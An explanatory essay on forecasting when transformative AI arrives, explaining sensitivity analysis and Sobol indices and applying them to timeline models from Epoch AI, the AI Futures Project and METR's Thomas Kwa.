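These failures don't show that a direct guess would be better. *Judgmental decomposition: when does it work?* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compared people's direct estimates of quantities with estimates they built by multiplying parts. Multiplying improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made estimates of other quantities worse. The compute needed for transformative AI, which might be 10²⁸ or 10⁴¹ FLOP, is extreme and uncertain. For a quantity that isn't, such as the share of firms that will use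 AI in two years, a forecaster may do as well by estimating it directly or extending the trend.

Forecasts made without a model can be inconsistent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave explosive economic growth a higher chance by 2070 than by 2100. A model that produces a probability for every year cannot produce that inconsistency. The tournament's median forecasts also did not beat simple trend extrapolation, so there is little reason to favor intuition over calculation.

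jefftk gives another reason to work in stages, which is that thinking through the steps guards against overlooking the ones that take time. It also lets people find out where they disagree, provided that the stages are clear. Sanders asked Christiano for his own probabilities in the paper's framework. Christiano could not supply them, because he did not know what level of robot quality or chip production the stages required, and thought that both depended on how good the algorithms were.

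## How can one find out which inputs decide the result?

The AI Futures Project's timeline model of December 2025 has 33 parameters, more than few readers have time to debate. Usually a few inputs cause most of the uncertainty, so it helps to find those first. *Sensitivity analysis* does this by measuring how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from *uncertainty analysis*, which measures how uncertain the result is overall. For example, an uncertainty analysis produces a 90% interval for the date of AGI, and a sensitivity analysis might find that the growth rate of computing causes 70% of the spread.

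### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest method, the modeller starts with every input at its best guess, then moves one input to the low and high ends of its range and records the result each time. The modeller then resets that input and repeats the process with the next. The results are easy to interpret because any change must come from the input that moved.

Changing one input at a time works well when the result is a pure product of the inputs, because doubling one factor doubles the product whatever the other factors are. Each input therefore has a fixed effect on a log scale. The method fails when the effect of one input depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. For example, if a laboratory needs researchers and computing in fixed proportions and has just enough of each, doubling either one alone changes nothing, but doubling both doubles the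 research. A modeller who tried the two increases separately would conclude that neither input matters.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), by Saltelli and Annoni, gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time, which Saltelli and colleagues repeat in their later paper. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the best guesses at its centre. Varying one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. Every tested point lies within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space, so the method leaves at least 99.75% unexplored.

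That percentage describes what the modeller has not tested. The model may behave no differently there, and the gap does no harm if the inputs' effects simply add up. But Saltelli and colleagues could confirm that the effects add up for fewer than a tenth of the models in 280 highly cited papers. Around a third of the papers changed one input at a time. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) had earlier put the share of faulty analyses far higher, at 96%, but it relied on keywords without anyone reading the articles and probably missed papers that used simple but adequate methods.

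### Letting every input vary

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem because it draws all the inputs afresh for each run. To see what one input does, the modeller can sort 10,000 runs by that input, divide them into 30 groups and average the result in each group. If the averages differ widely, the input matters on its own. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, use this picture to explain the first-order Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a result *Y* and an input *X*:

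**first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)**

E[Y | X] is the average result at a given value of *X*, so the top of the fraction is the variance of that average across values of *X*. The index is the share of the result's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of *X*.

The total index adds every interaction that involves *X*:

**total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y)**

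To estimate the total index of an input *X*, the modeller runs the model in pairs that differ only in *X*, takes half the average squared difference between the paired results, and divides by the variance of all results. If the index is near zero, the modeller can safely fix *X* at one value. A complete breakdown for ten inputs would have 1,023 terms, so analysts usually calculate only these two indices for each input.

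A timeline model shows the difference between them. Suppose the remaining gap in effective compute is either 3 or 9 orders of magnitude, and annual growth is either 2.4x or 10.7x, with even odds in each case.

| Yearly growth | Wait with a gap of 3 orders | Wait with a gap of 9 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 7.9 years | 23.7 years |
| 10.7× | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |

The gap alone accounts for 49% of the variance in the wait, the growth rate alone for 41%, and their interaction for the other 10%. The total indices, 59% for the gap and 51% for the growth rate, add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. Changing only the gap would change the wait by 16 years or 6 years, depending on the baseline growth rate.

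### Three factors and one that dominates

If the result is a product of independent lognormal inputs, one can calculate each input's share of the variance of the log result without simulation. For an input that is uncertain by a factor of *f* either way, that share is (log *f*)² divided by the sum of (log *f*)² over all the inputs.

| Uncertainty, either way | Log | Square of the log | Share of the variance |
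|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 7% |
| factor of 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 17% |
| factor of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76% |

Together, the three inputs make the product uncertain by a factor of about 14. Narrowing the first input's uncertainty from a factor of 2 to 1.4 cuts its variance to about a quarter, but reduces the combined uncertainty only from 14 to 13. Narrowing the third input's uncertainty from 10 to 5 reduces the combined figure to 8. If the first two were known exactly, the product would still be uncertain by a factor of 10.

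The shares do not reflect how hard each factor is to research. Somebody may be able to look up the first factor in an afternoon, while the third may stay uncertain after years of work. But a funder can use the shares to see how little looking up the first factor would reduce the uncertainty in the result.

Sobol indices rank inputs by their contribution to variance, which Puy and colleagues warn may be a poor measure when the results are highly skewed or have several peaks. If a few runs put AGI in the 2090s, those runs can supply most of the variance, and the indices then rank inputs by their effect on very late dates. Runs in which AGI never arrives have no date, so they cannot be included in the variance. A planner who cares about 2035 can instead analyse whether AGI arrives by then.

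### Early attempts with AI models

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model, in which AI can speed up AI research, and published an interactive version. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples, and a second one with a more aggressive distribution for the computation that full automation requires. It also ranks the parameters by importance, though Epoch AI calls that analysis "superficial". The second simulation is useful because it tests a range of values for the computation requirement instead of a single value. Crox later revised the same requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, which moved the forecast date by eight years.

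Epoch AI's timeline model, the *Direct Approach* of February 2023, depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured. It assumes that AI can transform science once a language model's scientific writing is indistinguishable from a scientist's. The first number is the length of text over which the AI must fool a judge, which Epoch AI set at about one scientific paper. The second is the "human slowdown factor", or how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell the two apart. The Direct Approach converts these numbers into a compute requirement using a *scaling law*, a formula that relates training computation to how well a model predicts text.

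Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports what happened when its researchers changed these numbers in the interactive model. (The ranges for judges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.)

| Setting | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults, with judges 6.6 to 433 times slower than ideal | 2033 |
| Judges 5 to 100 times slower | 2039 |
| Judges 2 to 5 times slower | 2076 |
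| Ten times as much text | 2057 |

The dates move so far because, under the scaling law, a model's predictions approach the best possible ones very slowly as computation grows. Fooling a judge for ten times as long takes roughly three million times as much computation, using the exponents that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first published for its law. Better judges have the same effect as a longer text, because only the ratio of the two numbers matters.

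Changes in the opposite direction moved the median much less, and never to before 2025. The model excludes any requirement that past training runs had already met, so the date could not move many years earlier. A bar chart of these effects would make it look as if the two inputs could only delay the date, but the asymmetry arises because the default is already close to that limit.

### The AI Futures Model

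The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it reaches the *Automated Coder* milestone. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the second stage, AI matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. In the third, AI improves itself towards superintelligence.

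The model estimates the requirement for an Automated Coder by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a threshold that the forecaster chooses. Eli Lifland's median threshold is about 125 years of skilled human work. The model converts that threshold into effective compute and draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding that AI can do. The curve has to match today's estimated speed-up and reach 100% at the Automated Coder milestone. Coding labour, research taste and computation for experiments then determine how fast software improves.

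The project's own sensitivity analysis, which it describes as basic, found that some parameters matter much more than others, and its website gives the five most influential ones their own sliders. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. At a value of 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. Several people have tried that value, with very different results:

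- Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, got 2034 instead of 2029 with his other settings unchanged. With the faster doubling of recent years, he got 2030.
- A reader who commented on titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model got 2042.
- Thomas Kwa of METR reports that the parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The same change can delay the milestone by five years or by twenty-one, depending on the other settings, so a single figure for the parameter's influence would be misleading.

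Kwa considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the parameter, and he built an alternative without it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his model, which has eight parameters. AI automates a growing share of research tasks, and the people concentrate on the rest:

**effective human labour = human labour ÷ (1 − automated share)**

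When half of the tasks are automated, the same staff get twice as much done. Labour and computation improve software, and better software raises effective compute. As effective compute grows, the automated share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis is better than a one-at-a-time test because he varied each parameter while sampling the others from their ranges. The two parameters that stood out were how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how much more efficient AI must become to automate another block of tasks. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires a 4.5-fold efficiency gain at one end of his range and a 67-fold gain at the other. Strong diminishing returns alone pushed the median date only to 2034. Kwa says a date after 2036 would require high values of both parameters.

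In 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts for an Automated Coder moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data among the reasons. A change in one measurement series can thus shift the forecast noticeably, as the parameter tests would suggest.

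In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead moved their dates only slightly earlier. They were somewhat more confident, though, because they had added methods that use AI companies' revenue and *uplift*, which is how much AI raises programmers' output. Each new method makes the forecast depend less on the time horizon, provided that the forecasters don't tune it to agree with the old one.

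### What the ranking leaves out

A sensitivity analysis ranks inputs within the ranges and the formula that the modeller supplies, and no calculation on the output would reveal that a range is too narrow. Suppose the modeller in the three-factor example enters the third factor as a single number. Its share of the variance falls from 76% to zero, the other two factors appear to account for 28% and 72%, and the result looks uncertain by a factor of 3.7 instead of 14. If the modeller instead gives the third factor a range of a factor of two, its share is 22%, and it still seems less important than the second factor.

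Some AI timeline models fix inputs that could change the result, so a variance analysis misses their influence. Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had fixed some growth rates at single values. A variance analysis of her model would have given those rates no influence, although correcting them later moved the forecast date by more than a decade. Kwa's model samples its eight parameters but uses fixed series for the future growth of computing and of human staff. His analysis therefore cannot rank these two inputs, even though he says a slowdown in both around 2030 could help delay automation.

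Users of the Direct Approach's interactive model also could not change its scaling law, which came from DeepMind. In 2024, Epoch AI tried to reproduce that law and found that it did not fit the data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into a separate version of the model, the median moved ten years earlier, from 2054 to 2044, and the compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. That version and the original use different assumptions, so one cannot simply subtract ten years from the original's forecast of 2033.

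Errors in the formula are even harder to find this way. With median parameters, the AI Futures Model predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model did. The project attributes roughly two of those years to new parameter values and slower growth in computing and staff, and the other three to changes to the equations, such as diminishing returns to research, a limit on computation for experiments and a corrected bug. Ranking the old model's parameters could not have revealed the effect of those changes to the equations.

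Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest analysis can produce a range of results too wide to be useful, which may tempt modellers to narrow the input ranges until the output looks better. A critic can also widen one input's range until that input dominates the result. Saltelli and colleagues recommend checking the input ranges for both problems.

### A checking procedure

The ranges should be based on past forecast errors where there are any. Two forecasts of training cost, made in 2020 and 2022, missed by factors of about 2 and 11. If errors of that size are typical, a 90% interval would extend a factor of about 18 either way. The trend-based projection for the start of 2027 extends a factor of two. The right width is probably in between, since the earlier forecasters had much worse data and two errors are a very small sample. A modeller who chooses a factor of two should still explain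 why the next forecast will be so much more accurate than the last ones.

Modellers should also state the correlations between inputs, even if they assume these are zero. The usual Sobol formulas assume independent inputs. When two inputs share a cause, the modeller can treat them as one group and calculate the group's share of the variance. In the three-factor example, the first two factors together cause 24% of the variance if they are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, their share is 38%, and the uncertainty of the product grows from a factor of 14 to a factor of 18.

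The modeller should then test the model against at least one rival formula, and can treat the choice between them as another input, drawn at random in each run. One example uses the two time-horizon curves from the AI 2027 dispute, steady and accelerating, and the two thresholds, a month and a half and ten years of work. With even odds throughout, the choice of curve causes about 60% of the variance in the wait, and the choice of threshold causes about 30%. The comparison is less informative if the formulas share assumptions. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took many parameter values from other timeline models, so his result of 2032 only weakly confirms Lifland's overall median of mid-2032.

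The next step is to back-test the model. METR considers this infeasible for Kwa's model as a whole, because AI automated very little research before 2025. But a modeller could still back-test its parts, for example by using data from 2022 to forecast the training compute or time horizons of 2025 and comparing the forecasts with the actual figures.

Kwa has suggested a partial test of the rest by comparing AI's effect on coding from one year to the next. If AI at the start of 2026 was as useful as having 1.6 times as many programmers, his formula implies that it had automated 37.5% of the work. If the share was 20% a year earlier and kept moving along the S-shaped curve at the same pace, it would reach 95% around the end of 2029. With a multiplier of 1.8, the AI Futures Project's actual estimate, it would reach 95% in autumn 2028. Neither multiplier was measured, so better data on how much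 AI now helps programmers could move this forecast by more than a year.

Finally, each input needs a prediction with a date and a named measure. Several are already on record: a training run of about $1 billion by the start of 2027, AI use by about 25% of US firms in early 2027, and AI assistance in 8% of US work hours in 2027. If one of these predictions is wrong, the modeller should revise that input and any others affected by the same cause. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo described a similar plan to compare measured speed-ups from AI with the model's predictions and adjust the parameters if they differ. The adjusted model will fit the old measurements because it was adjusted to match them, so its next prediction must be published before the next measurement.
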